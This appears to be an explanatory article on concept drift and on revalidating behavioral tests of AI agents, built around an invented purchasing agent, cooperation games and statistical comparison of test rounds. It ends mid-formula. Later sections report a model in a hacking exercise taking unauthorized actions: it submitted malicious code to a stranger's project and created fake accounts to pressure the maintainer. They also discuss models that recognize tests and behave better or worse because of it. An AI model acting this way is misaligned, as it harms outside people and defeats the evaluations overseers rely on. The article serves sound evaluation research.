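# Concept drift detection and continual revalidation of AI behavioral measures

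## What does a behavioral test predict, and what can make it out of date?

Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a measurement and the outcome people use it to predict. For example, a spam filter trained on one year's spam catches less of the next year's if senders change their wording. Behavioral tests of AI agents can go out of date in the same way. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as send messages, place orders and edit files. Before a company deploys an agent, it may test how honestly or cooperatively the agent behaves in a controlled setting, and use the score to decide what the agent may do. Whether the score is still a good guide six months later depends on what has changed, which may include things other than the agent.

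### Scores, outcomes and the thing under test

A *disposition measure* is a test score that should show how an agent tends to behave, such as its rate of cooperation in a game, rather than what it is able to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) separates capabilities, which are what a system would usually succeed at if it tried, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. For example, a purchasing agent may be able to cheat a supplier but never do it. The *criterion* is the later behavior in deployment that the score should predict, and *predictive validity* is how well the score predicts it. Psychologists usually express predictive validity as a correlation, where 0 means the score is no help and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

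A behavioral test is run on a *configuration*, which is a model version together with its instructions, tools, memory and settings. It matters that the whole configuration is tested and not just the bare model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young point out that a model answering a questionnaire gets a short description that states the relevant facts and a few answers to choose from. The same model inside an agent reads a long stream of emails, chat messages and files, has to work out which facts matter, and then acts through tools in an environment that responds. They conclude that the bare model's answers are unlikely to represent the agent's behavior, though they call their evidence preliminary and the question open. A repeated game is a better test than a questionnaire in one respect, because the agent makes moves and has to deal with the replies, but it is still very different from working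 in a purchasing department.

Even when a test evaluates whole agents, good scores don't necessarily carry over to new tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 149-team competition for industrial maintenance agents, with one public set of tasks and one hidden set. For planning, the public and hidden rankings of 20 teams correlated at 0.69, and average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. For execution, the correlation was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range was about −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion. The paper also uses the term "predictive validity", but to mean agreement between rankings on seen and unseen tasks. That definition doesn't involve time, and the tasks measure skill, so the results don't show whether a cooperation score from last spring still predicts conduct this autumn.

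Personnel psychologists began studying how far ahead a test score predicts performance decades before AI developers did. They compare applicants' test scores with the later performance of those who are hired, and they have often found that the correlation shrinks with time on the job. They call this problem *dynamic criteria*, because the performance that the test should predict changes as people learn and their rank order shifts. In *Adding a Dimension*, Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) gathered 54 sequences of correlations, each between one early test and performance at three or more later times, over spans from eight minutes to nearly 22 years. The correlation fell in 44 of them. The main objection, which Hulin and colleagues attribute to Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander (1985), is that the fall is a statistical artifact. Correlations shrink when people's performance becomes more alike or performance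 ratings become less reliable, even if the test is as good as ever. When Hulin and colleagues corrected for both effects, the fall usually got steeper, with a median drop of 0.29. But only 14 sequences had the data for both corrections, and the correction for reliability mostly relied on a proxy, because 90% of the studies did not report reliabilities. Undergraduate grades were also a clear exception. At more than 20 schools, they predicted law school grades about equally well in every year of study, while admission test scores predicted law school grades less and less well. The dispute continues. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (2019) cites a national panel's finding that the validity of general mental ability does not decline with time. However, it cites the finding to defend the use of old validity studies, which is a somewhat different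 question from how far ahead one person's score predicts.

The size of that decline probably does not generalize to AI agents. People get better at a job with practice, while most deployed models do not, or not in the same way, and the studies measured ability rather than cooperation. Still, a validity figure applies to a particular interval between test and outcome, so one that is accurate for behavior next week can be wrong for behavior next year.

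### An invented purchasing agent

In an invented example, a company wants an AI agent to buy supplies and keep agreements with suppliers. It tests the agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. In any single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Repeating the game gives the players a reason to cooperate, because each can punish a defection in later rounds. The agent cooperates in 80% of 500 matches. The company approves every configuration of the agent that scores at least 70%. Auditors then check a sample of real agreements and find that approved configurations break 2% of them.

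Write S for a configuration's score and Y for its later behavior, with Y = 1 when it breaks an agreement. The company's working knowledge is then a conditional probability:

P(Y = 1 | S ≥ 70%) = 2%.

The 2% alone does not show that the test is useful. If configurations that score below 70% also broke 2% of their agreements, the company could drop the test and lose nothing. Suppose, though, that the company once let some configurations with scores near 60% work under close supervision, and they broke 7%. The score then separates riskier configurations from safer ones, which gives the company a reason to use its approval rule.

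### Four kinds of drift

Four changes can make a behavioral test out of date, and each calls for a different response. In the table, X stands for the circumstances of deployment (the type of task, the users and the counterparts).

| Kind of drift | What changes | In the example | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score drift | the distribution of scores, P(S) | a configuration that scored 80% now scores 60% | re-measurement: run the same test again |
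| Input drift | the circumstances of deployment, P(X) | more of the orders involve a dispute | reweighting: recompute the old results for the new mix |
| Concept drift | the relation of later behavior to score, P(Y \| S) | configurations with the same score break more agreements | revalidation: collect new pairs of scores and outcomes |
| Instrument drift | what the test or its grader measures | new opponents play in the test under its old name | repair of the test |

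The machine learning literature divides these slightly differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. It calls a change in the inputs "virtual drift" and a change in the outcome given the input "real drift". The table uses "concept drift" more narrowly, for real drift with the test score as the input. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) treats time as a variable. Under this treatment, real drift is absent exactly when the outcome is independent of time given the input. For the purchasing agent, the relation has drifted if a forecaster who knows the score could predict the outcome better by also knowing the date.

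Cerqueira and colleagues note that one can detect virtual drift without any outcomes, but detecting real drift typically requires labeled data, which here means audited agreements. The company can find score drift in an afternoon by running 500 more matches, but running more matches can't show that the relation between matches and agreements has changed.

### When a fresh score helps and when it does not

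Suppose the company updates the agent's tools so that it can cancel an order with a single command instead of having to write to the supplier. The matches do not involve this tool. The agent still cooperates in 80% of them, as do the other approved configurations, but the auditors now find that approved configurations break 8% of their agreements, up from 2%. This is concept drift, because P(Y | S) has changed while S has stayed the same. Re-measurement would do harm here, because a new score of 80% would be falsely reassuring.

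Revalidation means pairing scores with outcomes again, under the new tools. If low scorers now break 25% of their agreements, the test still ranks configurations correctly, and the company only has to re-estimate the risk that each score implies and perhaps raise the passing threshold. If every configuration now breaks about 8% whatever its score, no threshold will help, and the company needs a different test.

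Suppose instead that the provider releases a new model version, the agent's score falls from 80% to 60%, and the agent then breaks 7% of its agreements. The supervised trial found the same rate for configurations with scores near 60%, so the relation between score and broken agreements still holds, but the old score is out of date. Someone who relied on the old score would have expected 2%, so the damage is about as bad as after the tool update. This time, though, rerunning the matches is enough to prevent it, because the new score is below 70% and the approval lapses without anyone having to wait for suppliers to complain.

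The company knows that the relation held only because it looked at outcomes. When it acts on a new score alone, it assumes that P(Y | S) is still the same. That may be reasonable after a small change, but the company should state the assumption explicitly.

When test scores predict late performance badly, psychologists ask whether the people have changed since the test or whether late performance depends on different things. In the terms used here, the first case calls for re-measurement, and the second, a changed job, calls for revalidation. Hulin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Dunham that used a tracking task to separate the two. If only the people had changed, tests given after the training should have predicted the final trial as well as the early tests predicted the first trial. They predicted the final trial better than the early tests did, but not that well, so fresh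 scores recovered part of the lost validity.

A larger study of students more strongly supports the view that the task changes. Dahlke, Kostal and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Abilities vs. Changing Tasks*, had up to four consecutive years of high school students' test scores and four years of the same students' college grades. This let them vary the age of the score while holding the year of the grades fixed, and vice versa. The age of the score made only a modest difference to how well it predicted grades, while changes in what drives grades from year to year had much stronger effects. *Commenting on the “Great Debate”*, a 2019 commentary on ability testing, reports that researchers have generally converged on this kind of explanation, in which the determinants of performance shift as people learn the task. Dunham found no support for changing task demands in his own results, so the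 answer may depend on whether one studies a short laboratory exercise or four years of college. None of this work concerns AI, but it is a reason not to assume that a recent score is valid.

If the company reruns the test and the new scores predict breaches better than the old ones did, the old scores may have been stale, or the second run may have measured the agent more accurately. *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting* (Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe, 1996) reviewed a similar finding for the US armed forces' aptitude battery, where scores from a second sitting predicted success better than scores from the first. The recruits might have changed between sittings, so that the later scores were closer to the truth by the time they did the job, or the second sitting might simply have contained less measurement error. The paper found no preponderance of evidence for either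 explanation. The two are easier to separate with an AI agent, because the company can store the old configuration and run it again. If the stored configuration also gets a more predictive score on the second run, the improvement comes from better measurement.

### A changed mix of tasks

Breaches among approved configurations can also rise from 2% to 8% without any change in how the agent treats any kind of task. Suppose some agreements are routine renewals and others involve a dispute over price or delivery, and the agent breaks the disputed ones far more often. The invented figures below compare the original situation with two later ones.

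| Situation | Share of routine agreements | Breach rate, routine | Breach rate, disputed | Overall breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| After a change in the task mix | 30% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| After the tool update | 90% | 7% | 17% | 8% |

An auditor who sees only the last column cannot tell the changed mix from the tool update, because in both cases the scores stay at 80% and the overall breach rate quadruples. P(Y | S) is an average of the breach rates for each task type, weighted by how common the type is, so it changes when the mix changes. This change is concept drift by the definition above, but it disappears when the auditor conditions on task type as well as score. *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, by Widmer and Kubat, describes the general phenomenon, in which the thing to predict depends on a hidden context and a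 shift in the context looks like a change in the concept.

If the company has recorded the task type of every audited agreement, it can predict the new overall rate from old data: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 11% = 8%. This reweighting costs almost nothing. If the company has not recorded the type, it has to pay for a full revalidation to learn something that was already in its files. The distinction doesn't matter to suppliers, who suffer the broken agreements either way, and the company may well decide to keep the agent away from disputes, but it can do so without discarding the test.

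*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a more general version of this accounting. The method constructs a shared distribution of inputs to link the old period and the new one, then splits a loss of performance into three parts: the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes on the shared inputs, the shift of inputs from the old distribution to the shared one, and the shift from the shared distribution to the new one. For the purchasing agent, the whole six-point rise comes from the inputs after the change in mix and from the relation between inputs and outcomes after the tool update, but most real cases will combine the two.

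Reweighting fails when the new tasks have no precedent. If the agent has only ever negotiated with people and starts to negotiate with other companies' AI agents, there is no old breach rate to reweight. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of change in outcomes given inputs is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap, so the problem is more than a lack of data. The paper offers a replacement measure that can be estimated from finite samples. The company has no earlier negotiations with AI agents to compare against, so it cannot say whether the agent treats them differently from before. It has to collect outcomes from the new negotiations.

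### A changed test

A score can also change because the test has changed. Counting cooperative matches in the prisoner's dilemma is mechanical, so the change is most likely to come from the opponents. If an engineer replaces the scripted opponents with more aggressive ones but keeps the test's name, the agent's score may fall from 80% to 65% with no change in the agent's disposition. The right response is to restore the old opponents, or to run the same configuration against both sets and work out how the scores correspond.

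Tests that use a second language model as a grader have more ways to go wrong. Patel and colleagues warn that rankings shift as grader models evolve, and that scores move when someone adjusts the grader's prompt. In one industrial system they cite, a language model's classifications agreed with those of a parallel rule-based program at a rate of 0.68, which rose to 0.91 after the prompt was redesigned. The choice of underlying model did not account for the gain. On a sample of 30 scenarios from another benchmark, model graders reached an agreement of 0.61, where 1 is perfect, while human experts agreed with each other at 0.74 to 0.82. Both results come from technical maintenance tasks. Whether a negotiator acted in bad faith is, if anything, harder to grade than whether a pump is failing, so there is little reason to expect graders of cooperation to be steadier.

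Instrument drift can hide a real change as well as produce a false one. If the grader becomes more lenient, the score can stay at 80% while the agent gets worse. Patel and colleagues argue that a ranking needs some component that does not depend on the grader, because otherwise there is no fixed reference for detecting the grader's drift.

*Test recognition*, an agent's ability to tell that it is being tested, does not fit neatly into one row of the table. Suppose that a new version of the purchasing agent recognizes the matches as a test and cooperates in them because of that. The score stays high while breaches rise, which is concept drift in the audit data. Collecting new pairs of scores and outcomes will only confirm that the test has stopped working. The remedy is a test that the agent cannot so easily recognize. The four kinds of drift describe patterns in data, and one cause can call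 for more than one remedy.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time, which affects how much old evidence is worth keeping. In a sudden change, the new situation replaces the old one at once, as when the company switches on a new tool for everybody. Old outcomes are good evidence until the change but become doubtful afterward.

Cerqueira and colleagues define a gradual change as one in which the old and new situations coexist for a while, with a growing share of observations coming from the new one. A staged release is an example, with 5% of orders going to the new version in the first week, then 20%, then all of them. During the transition, the overall breach rate describes neither version, so the company does much better to separate the orders by version than to watch the average. Cerqueira and colleagues use "incremental" only for a single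 situation that changes little by little, with no clear before and after. An agent whose memory fills up with notes on past suppliers could change in this way. The company then has no two versions to sort the orders by, and the old evidence loses its value bit by bit.

Recurring change brings an old situation back. Hinder and colleagues give seasonal effects as the typical cause. If the agent breaks more agreements at the end of each quarter, when budgets run short, evidence from last March predicts this March's behavior better than evidence from February does. A company that discards its old data after every alarm will have to rediscover this pattern every quarter. Its reference window, the stretch of past observations it compares new ones with, should cover at least one full cycle.

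Hinder and colleagues warn that two analysts can sample the same source over the same period and reach different conclusions about whether there was drift, simply because one sampled more often. For example, auditors who check agreements only every January will find a steady breach rate, however many breaches occur at the ends of the quarters.

### Why a model with frozen weights can still change

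A model's test results can go out of date even when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. This is because its behavior depends on the whole configuration, and the weights are only one part of it. Developers usually freeze the weights before release, and Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) treats an evaluation of a frozen model as valid until the developer's next update. This view doesn't account for changes to the rest of the configuration. A smaller problem, also noted in the post, is that providers disclose little about how often they update, so users may not know when an update happens.

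Classical work on concept drift studies changes in the data and in the relation between inputs and labels. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that drift in a deployed language model can also come from the model, the retrieval system that looks up documents for it, the tools, user feedback, or the policy that governs refusals. Xie models each response as a draw from a distribution that depends on the current prompt and the whole interaction history, so the same weights can produce different behavior after different histories. The argument does not establish how much deployed systems change in practice, which has to be measured.

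This can happen to the purchasing agent when a manager adds an instruction about cutting costs, a new tool makes cancellation easy, or the agent's memory collects notes about late suppliers, which it reads before each new deal. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative rightly says that memory and retrieval don't change the weights, but they do change what the model reads, and so they can change what it does. The software that serves the model also sets how much of a long conversation reaches the model and the numerical precision of its computations, and a change in either can change a close decision.

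A cooperation rate always describes an agent paired with a particular population of partners, so a change of partners matters more for it than for a measure like arithmetic accuracy. For example, an agent that deals with suppliers might follow a simple fixed rule of cooperating first and then copying whatever its partner did last. It will cooperate nearly all the time with cooperative suppliers and mostly cheat with suppliers who cheat. If the suppliers change, its cooperation rate will change even though its rule hasn't, and a test that uses the old partners will keep returning the old score.

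Continual learning, in which a model's weights update while it serves users, would mean that even the weights don't stay fixed after a test. In an example from a January 2026 post by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a coding assistant learns from user satisfaction that people who push back on a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less. A purchasing agent could similarly learn that small suppliers seldom complain about a broken agreement. According to the post, continual learning at scale had not yet arrived for frontier models. But even without it, a company can end up with a different agent from the one it tested. If the company stores only the model's name next to the 80% result, it can't later work out which part of the configuration changed.

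## How much do AI behavior and test results change over time?

An agent's test results can change because a developer releases a new version, a provider alters the model behind an existing name, or the test stops measuring what it once did. Researchers have measured all three kinds of change, and some are large. But most of the measurements come from different models at single points in time rather than from one agent followed over time, and the evidence from cooperation games comes almost entirely from comparisons between versions.

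### Cooperation across model versions

Versions differ most sharply in the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a shared pot or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 at each of six steps. Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75% of the pot and the other player 25%. Passing lets the pot grow, but the other player may then take the larger share. If neither player takes, both get nothing in the "zero-end" variant and split the pot equally in the "fair-end" variant. Two purely selfish players would stop at the first step in either variant. The last player does best by taking, so the player before should take first, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step.

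Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) gave both variants to eight models in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. In the fair-end game, GPT-5.1 passed at every step. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, took at every step from the third onward. Two copies of GPT-5.1 playing each other would therefore reach the equal split, while two copies of GPT-5.4 would stop with the pot at no more than half its possible size. In the zero-end game, GPT-5.1 did not become likely to take until the second half.

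The researchers showed each model every step separately instead of having the models play each other, and recorded the probability it gave to taking without letting it reason first. Each figure averages nine generations with different random seeds. They used two prompts, one telling the model it was a participant in a behavioral experiment and the other asking it to predict what a human participant would choose. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of prompt or variant, and minor rewordings made little difference. The comparison therefore separates a version effect from a prompt effect, at least for these prompts, but it covers only one pair of full-size models, measured once. Results from the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano can't establish which of the two is typical, because both smaller models mostly failed a test of whether they understood the rules. Saponara and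 colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have corrected for sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want, but they did not test this explanation.

Newer models also cooperate less in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) took ten samples per decision from nine models in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* The November 2024 version of GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection, while the eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, defected essentially every time. With only ten samples, a model that defects every time could still have a true cooperation rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Defection is also the standard game-theoretic answer in a single-round game, so the newer models may just be better at game theory. That would be a change in capability, and it wouldn't necessarily make them worse at keeping agreements with a supplier they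 will meet again.

Models also differ in how they judge other people's cooperation, which would matter if a company used one to rate its suppliers. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models with 43,200 short descriptions of one person helping or refusing to help another. Each prompt stated whether the model already considered the recipient good or bad, and the model had to label the potential helper good or bad. When the recipient was good, every model except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping and disapproved of refusing. When the recipient was bad, some models leaned toward *image scoring*, a rule under which refusing help is always bad, and others toward *simple standing*, under which refusing to help a bad person is fine.

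Most model families moved from image scoring toward simple standing as version and size increased. Pires and colleagues simulated a population of 100 agents who copy successful strategies and share the same opinions of one another. Cooperation averaged about 0.51 under image scoring and 0.75 under simple standing, out of a maximum of 1. The shift between releases would therefore increase cooperation considerably if people adopted the models' judgments wholesale, though results differ when people hold private opinions of each other.

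This shift is hard to attribute to the version alone because model size changed too. The Gemma 2 models show that size can matter within one generation. The 9-billion-parameter model mixed image scoring with simple standing, while the 27-billion-parameter model mixed image scoring with *shunning*, under which anyone who deals with a bad person looks bad, whether they help or not. All the models received the same prompts, so wording can't explain the trend, though it can also shift results. When the researchers added an instruction to maximize cooperation, every model they tried it on moved toward image scoring, whereas the newer releases had moved away from it.

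Rewording a game can alter how much a model cooperates, even if the game itself stays the same. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves, with outcomes stated as penalties. They multiplied all the penalties by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which doesn't affect which moves are best. Across 10,000 games in five languages, cooperation rates shifted substantially with the multiplier, often in opposite directions for different models. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if told "You are selfish" than if told "You are cooperative". For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this reversed at larger scales. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, partly because the Arabic and Chinese prompts stated the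 outcomes as penalties but told the model to maximize a reward.

Han and colleagues conclude that cooperation measures should not be treated as fixed model traits. Their study did not compare versions of the same model, but its conclusion is relevant to such comparisons. Giving both versions the same prompt keeps the wording constant, but the new version may react differently to that wording. It could also cooperate less than the old one when payoffs are in single digits and more when they are in the thousands. A company that wants to know whether an update made its agent less cooperative should test both versions with several wordings and payoff scales, and check whether the same version cooperates more each time.

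### Unannounced changes behind one name

Companies usually access a model by name through an endpoint, an address on the provider's servers that accepts requests. People have publicly raised concerns about models changing since at least 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each behaved differently from one release to another. Those releases were openly different versions, so the study is not evidence that a model changes while its name stays the same.

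Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes directly by sending the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from 10 providers. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of one), it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and some endpoints report the logarithms of the highest ones. The researchers recorded these log probabilities for the first token of each reply. The numbers fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, since a request may share a processor with different traffic each time, so the researchers compared the average of 24 readings with the average of the next 24. They flagged a change only if the average shift across tokens exceeded 1.0, which means probabilities changing by a factor of roughly 2.7, and was at least 12 standard deviations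 above what was usual for that endpoint.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied a lot between providers. Fireworks had nine changes in 4.1 endpoint-years of tracking, and OpenAI had none in 6.9. If an endpoint changed at the average rate and its changes were independent, it would have about a 35% chance of at least one change in six months. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose users might expect the most stability. Two of the 37 look like duplicates, since they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint of the same model.

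The true rate could be higher or lower. Nobody outside the providers knows when changes happened, and the strict thresholds probably missed small ones. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method also requires endpoints that report log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter reported them.

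A model's output distribution can change without its disposition changing. The method cannot distinguish between retraining, a move to different processors, and storing the model's weights at lower precision to save money. In one flagged case at the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. It would be surprising if such a change made an agent less honest. However, a small shift in probabilities can change an agent's decision when the options are close.

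Tracking can also miss changes in an agent's behavior. In three incidents in 2025, users of the social network X got a version of xAI's Grok with altered standing instructions. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Someone who tracked only xAI's direct endpoint could have missed these changes, because an instruction added inside one product need not affect the model served elsewhere. A company therefore has good reason to rerun its cooperation test after an alarm, but the old result may no longer hold even if there has been no alarm.

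Nobody appears to have published repeated runs of one cooperation test on one fixed configuration over several months. The closest example is DailyBench, which Chauvin and colleagues mention as an attempt to run a general benchmark on five models four times a day. Its developer stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Without such a record, it is hard to tell how much a cooperation rate drifts on its own. This uncertainty hardly matters for a difference as large as the one between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but it does matter when a purchasing agent's score falls from 80% to 76%.

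The missing experiment would not be difficult. A company could run the same 500 matches every month on two copies of an open-weight model, one on hardware and software it controls and the other on a commercial endpoint. The scores from its own copy would show how much the test fluctuates, and any extra change in the endpoint's scores would have to come from the provider.

### Contamination and loss of difficulty

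One cause of instrument drift is contamination, in which test material gets into a model's training data. The model's score may then reflect what it has memorized rather than how it behaves on new problems. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, notes that many test sets are public, and that even developers with policies against training on them struggle to keep them out of very large training sets.

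Cooperation tests have a particular problem because the prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, and a model will have encountered it in training even if a given test is never published. These games have no answer key to memorize, but a model can learn what they are for and which conduct evaluators like to see. Changing the payoffs or the players' names can prevent a model from recognizing a memorized prompt, but it doesn't remove this general knowledge.

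Another cause is that tests become too easy. Once every model gets nearly the same score, the test can't distinguish between them or detect further change in the same direction. The one-round prisoner's dilemma is close to this point, with eight of nine models almost always defecting. Kundu and colleagues found differences that the plain game didn't show by telling each model how similar its partner was to itself. Six of the eight moved from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%, but GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout, and Claude Haiku 4.5 peaked at 70% cooperation when the stated similarity was 80%.

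MLCommons reports that 26 AI benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100 on BenchRisk, a framework for assessing benchmark quality. The score is a judgment of how well a benchmark guards against becoming less useful over time, not a measurement of how fast that happened, and MLCommons cites it while promoting its own benchmark, AILuminate, which scored 75. Still, MLCommons has a sensible approach to maintaining AILuminate. It keeps the prompts private, holds some in reserve, and plans to replace a prompt when data show that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Each replacement changes the test, so scores from before and after it need to be linked.

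### Test recognition and the two readings of a better score

If a new version of an agent misbehaves less on a test, it may be better behaved, or it may just be better at noticing the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

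For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which AISI published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not doing so |
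|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | practical obstacles |

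The rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to near zero for later Claude models, but Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment rather than to better recognition of the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it respects its limits) in only 2% of its runs, and the later models did so much more often.

The models' stated reasons for stopping offer some support for a real improvement. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because they considered the attack harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it got stuck. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but their reasons suggest that GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. However, a model that suspects a test of its ethics may well give ethical reasons, so the reasons aren't conclusive. In a replay of the original incident, the researchers'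 reading of the transcripts suggested that Opus 5.5 improved partly because it suspected an alignment test, and that models with this suspicion generally did not attack.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse than it would in real use. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results, and it still attacked in 32%. If it believed that no real person was at risk, the test may overstate how often it would attack in a real situation. Similarly, a purchasing agent may be more willing to cheat its opponents if it notices that they are only scripts.

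Other researchers have directly changed models' recognition that they are being tested to see whether their behavior changes too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test, and safety-relevant behavior shifted, though the size and direction varied between models. Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed thoughts about evaluation in models' written reasoning, which changed how often the models took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026), however, made similar edits in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. These results can all be true if some models act on recognizing a test and others don't, so evaluators have to check each new model.

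Correlational evidence also suggests that models which mention being tested tend to behave more safely, but mentions are a poor measure of whether a model recognizes a test. When AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, the share of tests that the model identified when asked afterward rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the share in which it mentioned being tested without prompting fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that recognition was becoming less of a problem. Asking is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt the model to work out that it was being tested when it had not considered this during the task.

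Looking inside the model does not yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a "§" sign in its answers whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning it in its reasoning. None of the three families of methods they tried for reading the model's internal activity reliably predicted when the sign would appear. The model used the sign on 99.7% of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam and on almost none of the tasks in which it acted as an agent. The sign probably doesn't work well on agent tasks, since on one agent benchmark it appeared in only 0.4% of runs even when the instructions stated outright that this was an evaluation. Its rarity there may therefore not mean that agent tasks are harder to recognize as tests.

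None of the recognition experiments described here measures cooperation in a game, where recognition may be almost automatic. In the centipede study, one of the two prompts told the models they were in a behavioral experiment, and the other asked them to predict what people do in one. Part of the gap between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 may therefore come from how each model treats experiments. One could check by building the same payoffs into an email negotiation with a supplier, with no mention of a game. If GPT-5.4 still ended the deal early and GPT-5.1 did not, that would be much better evidence of a change in disposition.

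## How can two rounds of test results be compared?

Suppose the purchasing agent cooperates in 80% of 500 matches in March and in 76% of another 500 in September. The agent may have changed, or the gap may be luck, since even an unchanged agent's score usually varies between rounds. A *two-sample test* calculates the probability, called the p-value, that two batches of results from the same distribution would differ by at least this much. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as evidence of a change. This convention assumes a single comparison planned in advance, so checking repeatedly as the data grow requires other methods.

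### Two cooperation rates

If each match counts simply as cooperative or not, the usual method is a test of two proportions. It divides the difference between the rates by the difference that chance typically produces:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two cooperation rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of matches, and p is the rate in both batches combined. If nothing has changed, z falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. For March and September, z is 1.53, which gives a p-value of 0.13, so chance could reasonably explain the difference. If the September rate were 70%, z would be 3.65, and chance alone would produce a value at least that far from zero about once in 4,000 comparisons.

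The test detects only a change in the average. If the agent starts defecting against generous opponents and stops defecting against harsh ones, the rate can stay at 80% and the test will not detect the change.

The company should work out how many matches it needs before it runs them. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change (its *power*), the number per batch is approximately

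n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 80% to 70%, this gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 matches per batch. A fall from 80% to 76% requires about 1,680. With 500 matches per batch, the company had only about a one in three chance of detecting a real four-point fall, so the September result is weak evidence for or against such a fall.

Detecting a change in rare behavior takes much larger samples. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calculates that telling a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

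### Matches, rounds and graders

The 290 matches have to be independent of each other, and the rounds within a match are not. An agent that defects in round three will often defect in round four too, especially if its opponent retaliates. If a match has m rounds and any two of them have correlation r, the effective number of observations is

total rounds / [1 + (m − 1)r]

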